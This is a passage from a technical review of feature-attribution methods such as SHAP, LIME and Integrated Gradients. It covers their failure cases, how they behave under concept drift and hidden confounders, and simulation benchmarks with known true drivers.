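The missing condition makes a large difference. With $n=2$ and the two background values from the example, the sign is wrong for 30% of models. If the only background value is 0.775, the average square is still 0.6, but the sign is wrong for only about 2%. Analysts often centre their inputs before training, which makes the averages zero, so the result covers a common situation.

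### Tests on trained networks

Training might favour models for which attributions work better than the theorem guarantees. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular data sets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age) and three image collections (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 objects). For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples.

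They tested two uses of attributions. In the recourse task, the user must judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. In the spurious-feature task, the user must judge whether the output is sensitive to an input that it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. To get the true answers, they made 20 copies of each example, moved one input by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the model on every copy. For images, they did this for a sample of ten pixels.

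SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of each input's minimum. On some tabular tasks, three methods that are more local did much better than chance: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the example. On images, all the methods were close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, so a gradient at one point would better reflect how the network behaves in the surrounding region.

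These experiments are small, and the SHAP results for images come from an approximation that blocks out groups of pixels. The experiments also test small changes around the case. Marginal SHAP did well in the loan test by Chen and colleagues, but applicants in that test reset features to their average values. This moves the case towards the background data, which is much closer to the comparison SHAP makes.

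### Inputs that could not have changed the output

SHAP can also rank inputs misleadingly when there are only a few yes-or-no inputs and the SHAP values are exact. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. A set is minimal if dropping any member removes the guarantee.

One of their classifiers works like an alarm that sounds when it is not muted and exactly one of three sensors is triggered. Suppose it is not muted and no sensor is triggered, so it is silent. It would be silent even if it were muted, so the mute switch is irrelevant, but triggering any one sensor would set it off. With all 16 input combinations equally likely, the mute switch has a SHAP value of 0.172 and each sensor has −0.120, so the irrelevant input has the largest value in magnitude.

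The SHAP value for the mute switch reflects how the output varies over all 16 combinations. The alarm sounds in 3 of them, all among the 8 in which it is not muted, so learning that it is not muted doubles the probability of a sound. SHAP values do not show what could have changed the output in this case.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible input combinations, and in 1.9% an irrelevant input ranked first for at least one. Counted across every input combination of every function, the figures are about 10% and 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to functions with any number of inputs. Neither result shows how common such rankings are in trained models, which are not a random sample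 of all functions.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary inputs. If the first input is 1, the output is 1. If the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second input is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. All four input combinations are equally likely, and both inputs are 1 in the case to explain.

| Revealed inputs | Expected output | Is an output of 1 guaranteed? |
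|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | no |
| first | 1 | yes |
| second | 1.25 | no |
| first and second | 1 | yes |

The first input determines the output, but its SHAP value is 0 because it adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second. The second input adds 0.5 or nothing, depending on the order, so it receives the entire attribution of 0.25 even though it makes no difference to the output.

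### Other value functions

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva trace these rankings to the value function rather than to Shapley's rule. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a value function that depends on whether the revealed inputs are sufficient for the prediction. If a set of inputs is worth 1 when it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, the first input in the table gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0. In the alarm example, each sensor gets one third and the mute switch gets nothing.

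This corrects the rankings in both examples, but the new attributions measure only how much each input helps to settle the output. They add up to 1 rather than to the difference in output, and they are never negative, because revealing more inputs cannot remove a guarantee. The loan applicant could learn from them that her credit score helps to settle the decision, but not whether she should raise it.

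*VARSHAP* (2025) takes a different approach, with a local attribution based on variance that is meant to avoid the dependence on distant behaviour.

### When attributions are informative

The impossibility theorem does not apply to linear models because their slope is the same everywhere. A user who knows how far an input is from its average can recover its coefficient from the marginal SHAP value. But she can't infer the coefficient's sign from the attribution's sign alone. If her credit score is below average, a positive attribution means the coefficient is negative, so raising the score would lower the output.

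For models between linear models and large networks in complexity, what attributions leave undetermined depends on what the user already knows about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models that a user considers possible given the prediction. They call an explanation informative if keeping only the models that match it leaves a less complex set, where a set's complexity is its ability to fit random labels.

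By this measure, SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for a case depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with the case. A deep tree can fit any finite sample in tiny regions that avoid all such points, and still match the required average. The SHAP values therefore don't restrict how the tree labels the sample.

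The same holds for sums of deep trees that each use a single input, even though marginal SHAP gives each input exactly its own tree's output minus that tree's average. This value is correct at the explained point, but the tree's output could be almost anything elsewhere. Gradients are informative if the user knows that the slope is bounded and cannot change too quickly. Günther and colleagues conclude that developers should disclose such properties of a model along with the explanation, or show that the explanation is stable in a region around the case.

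Attributions are also ambiguous when inputs are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when some inputs nearly duplicate others (collinearity), no feature ranking based on a single model can be faithful to that model, stable and complete at once.

### Running the model on altered inputs

Anyone who can run the model can answer a local question directly. For $x^2-x$, running the model at 1 and 1.1 shows that the output rises from 0 to 0.11. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then choosing a method that answers it, even if that method is just running the model repeatedly.

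They give a guarantee for detecting whether the output responds to an input. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in the input. The user draws $n$ random values within a range of length $\delta$, runs the model on each and reports a response if any output differs from the original. This never produces a false alarm. According to the paper, it detects a response of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

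$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs vary together. For ten inputs, $L=1$, a range of 5% and a response of 1%, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detection. Their proof does not cover the case where the largest response is at the edge of the range. If it is at a corner, where all ten inputs reach their limit together, random draws need about 22 million runs. An even grid with three values for each input detects every such response, including those at the edge, in 59,049 runs for ten inputs or three runs for one.

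Running a trained model more times only provides more information about that model. In the linear example from the previous section, the model trained on $X$ alone has a slope of 3.5, partly because of the unrecorded driver $Z$. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to this model because it is linear, but more runs would only confirm the slope. A value function based on sufficiency gives $X$ all the credit because $X$ is the only input.

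Training would produce the same model if $X$ had an effect of 3.5 and $Z$ did not exist, so no explanation computed from the model and its recorded inputs can reveal $Z$.

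## Theory: which changes in the world an attribution can register

A SHAP value depends on the trained model, the recorded inputs of the case being explained and the background data, but not on the outcome that later occurred. If the model and background data stay the same, events in the world can change the value only by changing those inputs. The same is true of Integrated Gradients, with a baseline in place of the background data.

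### Frozen models

When a model is frozen, meaning that people use it on later data without retraining it, covariate shift can change the distribution of its SHAP values because its inputs change. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, use this to compare a model's behaviour on old and new data when the new outcomes are not yet available. By completeness, two cases with different outputs must differ in at least one attribution. Attributions can also shift when the distribution of outputs does not. In one of the paper's examples, a model adds two inputs, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the inputs swap ranges, the distribution of outputs stays the same, but the first input's average attribution rises by 1 and the second's falls by 1.

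A change in the correlation between inputs can have a similar effect. Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two independent inputs, then raised their correlation to 0.2 without changing the distribution of either one. With 50,000 cases from each period, a standard statistical test found no difference in either input but very strong evidence of a difference in the SHAP values. If a model returns the exact product, marginal SHAP with the original background data gives each input half the product, and the higher correlation raises the average of that half from 0 to 0.1.

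For a linear model $a_1x_1+a_2x_2$, marginal SHAP would miss this change if one looked at each input separately, because the attribution of the first input depends only on $x_1$. Conditional SHAP, recomputed for the new correlation $\rho$, gives the first input

$$\phi_1=a_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(a_2x_1-a_1x_2)$$

when both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1.

Concept shift does not change any of these attributions if the inputs stay the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis, gives an example in which two independent inputs swap their coefficients. Suppose the outcome is twice the first input plus the second, and later becomes the first plus twice the second. If the two inputs have the same distribution as each other, the overall distribution of outcomes does not change either, only which outcomes go with which inputs.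 The attributions of a frozen model still assign the first input 2 per unit. Those of a second model trained on the new outcomes would assign it 1, but training that model requires having the outcomes.

An exception arises when past outcomes are inputs, as they often are in forecasting. Suppose the ice-cream kiosk predicts each day's sales as 50 plus half of yesterday's sales, which average 100. A rival opens and sales fall to 60. The next day's forecast is 80, which is 20 below average, and SHAP attributes that difference to yesterday's sales. The rival's effect therefore appears in the attribution a day late, credited to past sales instead of the rival.

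### The linear example over time

In the linear example $Y=2X+3Z+\text{noise}$, $X$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and $Z$ is unrecorded. Suppose their correlation is 0.5 during training and falls to 0 afterwards. The frozen model learned a slope of 3.5, so it still attributes 3.5 to $X$ at $X=1$, while a model trained on the new data would attribute 2. The effects of $X$ and $Z$ on $Y$ are the same in both periods, but $X$ is no longer a proxy for $Z$.

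In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) classify changes by their causal origin. They call a change "confounder drift" when it occurs in a variable that links an input to the outcome by a route other than the input's own effect. In their medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the distribution of severity changes, the observed relation between treatment and recovery can change too, even though the treatment works as before at each level of severity. They note that the treatment's average effect over all patients also changes, which can happen if the treatment works differently in mild and severe cases. In the linear example, the effect of $X$ is 2 whatever the value of $Z$, so its average would stay the same.

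We cannot tell from records of $X$ and $Y$ alone whether the effect of $X$ stayed at 2. The records would look the same if $Z$ did not exist, the effect of $X$ had fallen from 3.5 to 2, and the noise had grown by a matching amount. Barboza and colleagues make this point about unobserved confounders in general.

Now suppose instead that $Z$ has no effect during training and later acquires a coefficient of 3. $Z$ is then an emerging factor, like the new tax in an example by Barboza and colleagues, where demand at first depends only on price and later also on the tax. The frozen model learned a slope of 2, so the attribution to $X$ at $X=1$ remains 2. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent, the attribution is still 2 after retraining, so it doesn't reflect the effect of $Z$ even then. If their correlation is 0.5, the attribution after retraining is 3.5. Someone comparing the two models would think that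 $X$ had become more important, although its own effect is unchanged.

### Other reasons why retraining changes attributions

A model's attributions can change after retraining even when the relation between inputs and outcome has not. Suppose the outcome is always $x^2$ and an analyst fits a straight line. The best slope is 1 when $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 3 when it is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The attribution per unit of $x$ triples because the line approximates a different part of the same curve.

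Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* that covariate shift alone can make a new model necessary for linear regression, but not for decision trees or nearest-neighbour methods. They also prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes and a sufficiently flexible class of models, concept shift occurs exactly when there are two periods for which no single model is close to the best in both.

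The recorded outcomes can also become less reliable. In *Feature Relevance Analysis to Explain Concept Drift*, Siirtola and Röning (2023) studied models that recognise human activities and are regularly updated with labels of declining quality. They found that each of a few causes of deterioration changed the relevance of the inputs in its own way, so they could identify the cause from the change, but only among causes listed in advance.

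### Loss attribution

Loss attribution divides the model's error among the inputs instead of its output. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, apply it to forecasts, with each input at each past time step as a separate player. Under squared error, the value function is

$$v(S)=-\bigl(y-f_S(x)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f_S(x)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the others have their averages from the training data. The formula contains the outcome $y$, so analysts can use it only after the outcome has occurred. A positive share means that the input reduced the error, and a negative one means that it increased it.

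Averaged over many cases, the shares add up to the reduction in loss that the inputs achieve together:

$$\sum_i\phi_i=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f_\varnothing)^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))^2\bigr].$$

The last term is the loss that remains when the model has all its inputs. Loss attribution does not divide this remainder among the inputs, so the effect of an unrecorded driver can appear in it.

In the emerging-factor example, the frozen model is $2X$. While $Z$ has no effect, predicting 0 for everyone gives an average squared error of 4 plus the noise variance. Using $X$ reduces this to the noise variance alone, so the share of $X$ is 4. When an independent $Z$ becomes active, the error rises to 13 plus the noise variance when predicting 0, and to 9 plus the noise variance when using $X$. The share of $X$ is still 4, and the new factor appears only as an increase of 9 in the model's remaining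 error.

With a correlation of 0.5, the error of predicting 0 rises to 19 plus noise. The model's errors still consist of $3Z$ and the noise, so the remaining loss is 9 plus noise. The share of $X$ therefore rises from 4 to 10, even though neither the model nor the effect of $X$ has changed. $X$ is now a proxy for $Z$, so predictions based on it reduce the error by more. Loss attribution registers the change but assigns part of it to $X$.

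More generally, if the frozen slope is $b$ and the best slope for the new data is $c$, the share of $X$ is $2bc-b^2$. In the example of the falling correlation, the frozen slope is 3.5, and the share of $X$ drops from 12.25 to 1.75 when the best slope falls to 2. If the correlation fell to −0.5, the best slope would be 0.5 and the share would be −8.75, so the model would predict better without $X$.

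Zhao and colleagues found harmful inputs of this kind in weather forecasting models. They replaced inputs with their averages in order of loss share, starting with the most helpful. Partway through, the forecasts became worse than with every input replaced, because the remaining inputs increased the error.

An input's share in a single case depends heavily on unrecorded drivers. The two people with $X=1$ from the static example differ only in $Z$, which gives them outcomes of 8 and −1 without noise. The frozen model $2X$ predicts 2 for both. For the first person, $X$ reduces the squared error from 64 to 36, a share of 28. For the second, it increases the error from 1 to 9, a share of −8.

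A change in total loss is not a reliable sign that a model needs replacing. Hinder and colleagues point out that a fixed model's loss can change while the best model stays the same, and that the best model can change while the fixed model's loss stays the same. Both cases occur in the linear example. When an independent $Z$ becomes active, the loss of the model $2X$ rises by 9, but no other model based on $X$ would do better. If $Z$ is already active and its correlation with $X$ then rises from 0 to 0.5, the loss of $2X$ stays at 9 plus noise, but the best slope is now 3.5. The total loss would not show this second change, but the share of $X$ would rise from 4 to 10.

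### The choice of background period

For a linear model, marginal SHAP multiplies each input's slope by the input's distance from its background average, so the attribution changes with the background period. Suppose a frozen model has a slope of 2, and $X$ averaged 0 in the training period, 1 in the past month and 2 during the last recession. At $X=1$, the attribution is 2 against the training period, 0 against the past month and −2 against the recession. All three are correct, but each is $X$'s contribution to the difference between the output and its average over a different period.

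The choice of background data determines whether covariate shift is visible in the attributions. In the example with swapped ranges, the attributions change only if the background data still come from the old period. If an analyst replaces them with new data, each input again varies by half a unit around its average, and the attributions have the same distribution as before. For any linear model, updating the background every month makes each input's average attribution zero every month. A fixed background is therefore better for tracking change, while a recent one is better for explaining why a case differs from others in the same period.

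When inputs interact, the background can also change their ranking. In the income example, hours received more credit than education. If average hours rise from 0.5 to 1, education receives 0.5 and hours receive 0, because the person's hours are no longer unusual.

Loss attribution also depends on the background. If the average of $X$ shifts from 0 in training to 1 and $Z$ has no effect, the share of $X$ is 8 with the training average as the reference and 4 with the new average. But changing the background period cannot make attributions of a frozen model's output reveal an emerging factor that is independent of the recorded inputs, because background data contain only those inputs.

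### Tracing a change to recorded inputs

Researchers who study data over time usually call any change in distribution "concept drift". In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) treat the date of each record as a variable. Drift then means that the data and the date are statistically dependent, and concept shift means that the outcome depends on the date even when the inputs are known.

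*Analysis of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, 2020) uses this idea to define which features account for a drift. A set of features is "drift inducing" if, once their values are known, the other features contain no further information about the date. In the paper's example, heating a closed cylinder of gas raises the temperature, and the pressure rises with it. If the relation between temperature and pressure is stable, temperature accounts for the drift, and the change in pressure follows from it.

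Checking each feature separately can miss a change in how the features relate to each other. If the data points lie around (−1, −1) and (1, 1) in one period and around (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the next, each feature has the same distribution in both periods, although the relation between them has reversed.

Hinder and colleagues prove that the smallest drift-inducing set of features is unique if every combination of feature values has positive probability density. The set then contains exactly the features that improve a prediction of the date made from all the others. The condition would fail if temperature and pressure followed an exact gas law and were measured without error, because each would determine the other, and either one could account for the drift.

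A unique answer may not identify the cause. Suppose the data contain two imperfect measurements of a gas's temperature but not the true temperature. When the gas heats up, each measurement adds information about the date that the other lacks, so both are drift inducing, although neither caused the change. The definition also always gives an answer, because the set of all recorded features accounts for any drift in the data.

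In the linear example with an independent emerging factor, the definition selects both $X$ and $Y$, because large differences between $Y$ and $2X$ are typical of the later period and calculating them requires both variables. The result correctly places the change in the relation between $X$ and $Y$ but contains nothing about $Z$. It also includes $X$, even though neither the distribution of $X$ nor its effect has changed.

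Hinder and colleagues tested their approach on simulated networks in which all variables except the date were features in the data. Their method based on independence tests identified the features that had not drifted with F1 scores of 0.98 to 1 (the F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). For drift-inducing features, the scores were only 0.46 to 0.81. Hinder and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of inferring causal directions from data.

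If outcomes are available from both periods, one can look for inputs whose relation to the outcome has changed. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the old model and fit a correction to the new data that uses as few inputs as possible. In the linear example, if the emerging factor has a correlation of 0.5 with $X$, the correction to $2X$ is $1.5X$, and the method would identify $X$ as the input that had shifted. If the factor is independent of $X$, the correction is zero and the method identifies no shifted input, although the model's errors have grown.

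Lyu and colleagues tested the method by changing the effects of randomly chosen inputs in three medical data sets and measuring how often it ranked an altered input above an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5. When few inputs had changed, the best version averaged between 0.86 and 0.99 across the data sets, compared with 0.76 to 0.82 for the difference in SHAP values between two separately trained models. These are good results, but the test covered only shifts in recorded inputs.

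Lyu and colleagues also compared hospital admissions for COVID-19 before and after the arrival of the Omicron variant. The top-ranked input was respiratory failure, whose association with hospitalisation had weakened. This fits medical evidence that Omicron caused less severe disease of the lower respiratory tract. The variant's effect appears as a change in the weight of a recorded diagnosis, and recognising the variant as the cause takes outside knowledge. Lyu and colleagues say their method is not designed to identify direct causal mechanisms. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) describes work on causal explanations of drift as very limited.

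### The linear example under each kind of change

The table gives attributions at $X=1$ and losses excluding the noise variance. The background data come from the training period for the frozen model and from the new period for the retrained model.

| Kind of change | Model | Output attribution to X | Loss attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: average of X rises from 0 to 1, Z has no effect | frozen | stays at 2, but the average over all cases rises from 0 to 2 | share of X rises from 4 to 8, remaining loss stays at 0 |
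| Same | retrained | falls from 2 to 0 | share of X stays at 4, remaining loss stays at 0 |
| Correlation of X and Z falls from 0.5 to 0 | frozen | stays at 3.5 | share of X falls from 12.25 to 1.75, remaining loss rises from 6.75 to 11.25 |
| Same | retrained | falls from 3.5 to 2 | share of X falls from 12.25 to 4, remaining loss rises from 6.75 to 9 |
| Z emerges, independent of X | frozen or retrained | stays at 2 | share of X stays at 4, remaining loss rises from 0 to 9 |
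| Z emerges, correlation with X is 0.5 | frozen | stays at 2 | share of X rises from 4 to 10, remaining loss rises from 0 to 9 |
| Same | retrained | rises from 2 to 3.5 | share of X rises from 4 to 12.25, remaining loss rises from 0 to 6.75 |

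## Simulations in which the true drivers are known

In a simulation, researchers write the rule that generates the outcome, so they can compare each input's attribution with its true effect. They can also hide a driver from the model and see which remaining inputs, if any, are credited with its effect.

The comparison matters because many people read attributions as statements about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers, published up to January 2026, that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% of the papers presented explanations of a model as evidence about the real outcome. One, for example, took SHAP values to indicate which smartphone features customers prefer. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other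 125.

Wang and colleagues counted both causal claims and statements that an input is associated with the outcome, as long as the statement was about the real outcome and not the prediction. They classified the papers by hand, had a language model classify them separately, and re-examined the cases where the two classifications differed.

### Rankings when every driver is recorded

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, tests how well explanations rank inputs (the views are theirs, not the Bank's). They generated data with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, where the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. In one version, the inputs are independent. In the other, most pairs of inputs are weakly correlated and a few strongly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. Cickovic and Serafino consider this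 pattern typical of credit-risk and economic data.

They trained four models on each version: a linear regression, a neural network, and two models that combine many decision trees (a random forest and gradient boosting). They explained the models with SHAP, LIME and two methods that describe a model as a whole. A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes as one input varies. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among the rows and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

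They repeated the experiment 500 times and compared each method's ranking with the order of the true coefficients, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With ten inputs, ranking the most important one last and the others in the correct order gives a correlation of 0.45.

With independent inputs, agreement was close to 1 for all four methods. With correlated inputs, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three strongest drivers dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no effect moved up.

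Cickovic and Serafino blame the explanation methods, which treat inputs as independent. But they compared the explanations with the rule that generated the data rather than with the behaviour of the trained models. Their scores therefore also reflect any mistakes the models made in learning the rule.

Suppose a linear regression has learned the true coefficients and every input has mean 0 and variance 1. Marginal SHAP then gives input $j$ an attribution of $\beta_jx_j$, its partial dependence plot has slope $\beta_j$, and shuffling it raises the average squared error by $2\beta_j^2$. All three methods rank the inputs correctly, however strongly the inputs are correlated. A low score for a linear regression would therefore need another cause, such as poorly estimated coefficients, inputs on different scales or the use of conditional SHAP.

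Tree-based models are more likely to get the rule wrong. A tree can capture part of a driver's effect by splitting on a correlated input, so the trained model responds to an input that has no effect on the outcome. An explanation that ranks this input highly describes the model accurately but counts as an error in this test.

Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping correlated inputs and reporting one attribution for each group. This would help when a model's choice between two similar inputs is arbitrary, but not when a driver is omitted, because the group would still receive the credit its members carry as proxies for that driver.

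Wang and colleagues applied the same explainer to the true rule and to the trained model, then compared the two rankings. This benchmark comes closer to isolating what the model learned, because if both rankings come from SHAP, a difference between them mostly reflects a difference between the model and the rule.

They generated 81 data sets of 5,000 rows with a yes-or-no outcome, one for each combination of four settings:

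| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 10, 20 or 30 |
| Correlation between one pair of inputs | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Number of squared terms in the rule | 0, 5 or 10 |
| Number of products of two inputs in the rule | 0, 5 or 10 |

For each data set, Wang and colleagues searched several families of models for the most accurate one. SHAP's average rank agreement was high, but it dropped to about 0.5 in the worst cases. Of the four settings, correlation worsened the results the most.

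Part of that damage was unavoidable, because in a third of the data sets one input has a correlation of 1 with another and is an exact copy of it. Suppose the rule gives the original a coefficient of 0.8 and the copy −0.6. Since the two always have the same value, the outcome depends only on the sum of the coefficients, 0.2. Both inputs count as strong drivers in the benchmark, but their separate effects cannot be learned from the data. In real data too, strong opposing effects can be undetectable when two drivers always move together, even if both have been recorded.

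Wang and colleagues also moved one input while holding the others fixed, and checked whether that input's attribution changed in the same direction as the true outcome. SHAP again did well on average, and its worst cases were less severe than for ranking. LIME's worst cases fell to about 0.5, roughly what guessing would achieve.

Wang and colleagues' result does not contradict the near-chance results for SHAP in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, because the two tests differ. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, the user had a single attribution and had to guess which way the output would move. Wang and colleagues recomputed the attribution after changing the input. For a model that adds up separate functions of each input, marginal SHAP then changes by exactly as much as the output does, so their test gives the same information as running the model before and after the change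 and comparing the outputs.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Several models can predict equally well while relying on different inputs. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. To measure it, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each data set, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy, and ranked each model's inputs by average absolute SHAP value.

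An input's highest and lowest ranks differed on average by about 10% of the number of inputs, but some gaps were much larger. In one data set with 20 inputs, the same input ranked first for one model and eleventh for another.

Wang and colleagues trained models of varying quality on the same data and found that SHAP's direction score, which runs from 0 to 1, improved by 0.104 for each increase of five percentage points in accuracy. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for a trustworthy explanation but not sufficient.

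One proposed check is whether equally accurate models have similar explanations. Across the data sets, agreement between the models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.792 with how well SHAP recovered the true ranking, and the figure for LIME was 0.695. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.088 for SHAP. Agreement between explanations was a much weaker guide to whether they had the direction of effects right, with correlations of 0.326 for SHAP and 0.217 for LIME.

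Averaging the explanations of the ten models was less successful. The paper's main text reports that this improved SHAP's direction score, but its appendix reports a significant decrease. Either way, some data sets still had poor scores.

The agreement check works when the data don't determine which recorded inputs matter, but it would not detect an omitted driver. In the linear example from the theory sections, where the unrecorded $Z$ raises the slope on $X$ from 2 to 3.5, ten accurate models would all have a slope near 3.5 and agree almost perfectly. The simulations by Wang and colleagues included every driver among the inputs, so the correlation of 0.792 does not measure how well the check works when a driver is missing.

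### Hidden drivers in the subscription example

In the subscription simulation by Dillon and colleagues, introduced earlier, the model has eight recorded features but lacks two of the drivers, customers' need for the product and the number of bugs they have encountered.

Discounts, advertising spend and bug reports had the largest average SHAP values, but all three were misleading guides to what causes renewals.

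| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | slightly positive | negative | customers with less need get larger discounts |
| Advertising spend | none | positive | it summarises two recorded drivers |
| Bug reports | none | positive | customers with more need report more bugs |
| Sales calls | positive | positive but too small | some of the credit goes to customer interactions, which sales calls cause |
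| Regional economy | positive | about right | it is independent of the other features and the hidden drivers |

Missing drivers explain only the errors for discounts and bug reports. Advertising spend depends on monthly usage and how recently the product was upgraded, both of which are inputs to the model. Advertising still received credit because it combines information about both drivers in one feature, which makes prediction easier.

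Dillon and colleagues estimated the effect of advertising on renewal with double machine learning, which first removes whatever the other recorded features can predict about both advertising and renewal, and then relates what is left of the two. The method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For discounts, it estimated a large negative effect because it cannot adjust for a need that nobody recorded.

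The published code makes it possible to work out how strong the hidden driver is. Leaving out several terms, the rule for renewal is

$$\text{log-odds}=7\,(0.18\,\text{need}+0.05\,\text{discount}+0.10\,\text{economy}+\dots),$$

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of renewing. Need has a standard deviation of about 1, so an increase of one standard deviation directly raises the log-odds by 1.26, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. Discounts range from 0 to 0.5. Going from no discount to the largest one raises the log-odds by 0.175 and multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

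Need and discount have a correlation of about −0.58 in this simulation. If we assume a linear relation and ignore the other features, need is about 0.65 lower when the discount is 0.1 larger. The larger discount itself adds 0.035 to the log-odds, but the lower need subtracts about 0.82. The model learns the sum of the two, and the contribution from need is more than 20 times as large as the discount's true effect. Usage and bug reports also carry some information about need, so the distortion in the full model is probably smaller.

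Each bug a customer encounters slightly lowers the chance of renewal, while greater need for the product raises it. Both drivers are hidden, and SHAP assigns their net effect to the number of bug reports.

### Fidelity when a driver is missing or its effect differs

In the 2024 conference paper *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues studied whether missing drivers and shifts make explanations worse for one group of people than for another. They measured fidelity, the share of cases in which LIME's linear approximation gives the same answer as the model. This calculation does not use the true outcome, so an explanation can have perfect fidelity to a model that is wrong.

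The simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues contain 20,000 data points in two groups. A yes-or-no outcome depends on two variables, $C$ and $L$, and $L$ depends partly on $C$ and partly on group membership. They trained a logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) and a neural network on 70% of the data. They then explained predictions for the other 30% and calculated the difference in fidelity between the groups.

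They simulated omission by withholding $C$ from the models and varying its direct effect on the outcome. They simulated concept shift by making the effect of $L$ depend on the group. According to their formula, the coefficient of $L$ is always 0.5 in the advantaged group, while in the disadvantaged group it is −0.5 under "moderate" shift and −1.5 under "high" shift. They trained the models on both groups at once, so the experiment resembles pooling data from two periods more than applying a frozen model to new data.

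| Change in the simulation | Inputs | Gap for the network | Gap for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of C rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | without C | 0.27% to 1.55% | 0.03% to 0.06% |
| Same | with C | 0.13% to 0.09% | 0.05% to 0.07% |
| Concept shift goes from moderate to high | without group | 3.70% to 27.63% | 0.09% to 0.04% |
| Same | with group | 1.47% to 5.92% | 0.17% to 0.55% |

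The gap of 27.63% is large. For example, if LIME matched the network for 95% of one group, it would do so for only about 67% of the other. Omitting $C$ has a much smaller effect, although for the network this effect clearly grows with the strength of $C$.

Logistic regression's fidelity gap stayed below 0.1% because LIME approximates a linear model with another linear model. This small gap doesn't make the model a better guide to the outcome. Without group membership, logistic regression cannot represent an effect of $L$ that is positive in one group and negative in the other, and Mhasawade and colleagues found that the difference in its accuracy between the groups grew with the concept shift.

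Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that leaving out group membership hides its importance for the network's predictions. Their formulas point to a more specific mechanism in the concept-shift simulation, where $L$ is close to $0.3C$ in one group and $0.7+0.3C$ in the other. A network with access to $L$ and $C$ can therefore infer most people's group without being given it. The network can then apply a different rule to each group, which LIME's linear approximation would have trouble capturing. In that case, $L$ and $C$ together act as a proxy for group membership, which has no entry in the explanation.

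In a third experiment, on covariate shift, Mhasawade and colleagues removed low values of $L$ from the disadvantaged group's training data but kept them in the test data. When the training data covered only 20% of that group's range, the network's gap was 4.46% with group membership as an input and 0.84% without it. With full coverage, both gaps fell to 0.18%. Group membership has no direct effect on the outcome in this simulation, so the network could learn a false pattern when it was included.

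They then repeated the tests on Adult, a standard data set of 48,842 people used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The abstract describes the results for omission and concept shift as consistent with the simulations, but the paper's tables show the opposite direction. Leaving out nationality lowered the fidelity gap from 8.3% to 7.0% for the network and from 1.7% to 1.3% for logistic regression. Leaving out gender, the group variable, lowered it from 7.8% to 6.7% for the network and from 6.3% to 4.6% for logistic regression. In the simulation with high concept shift, leaving out the group variable had raised the network's gap from 5.92% to 27.63%.

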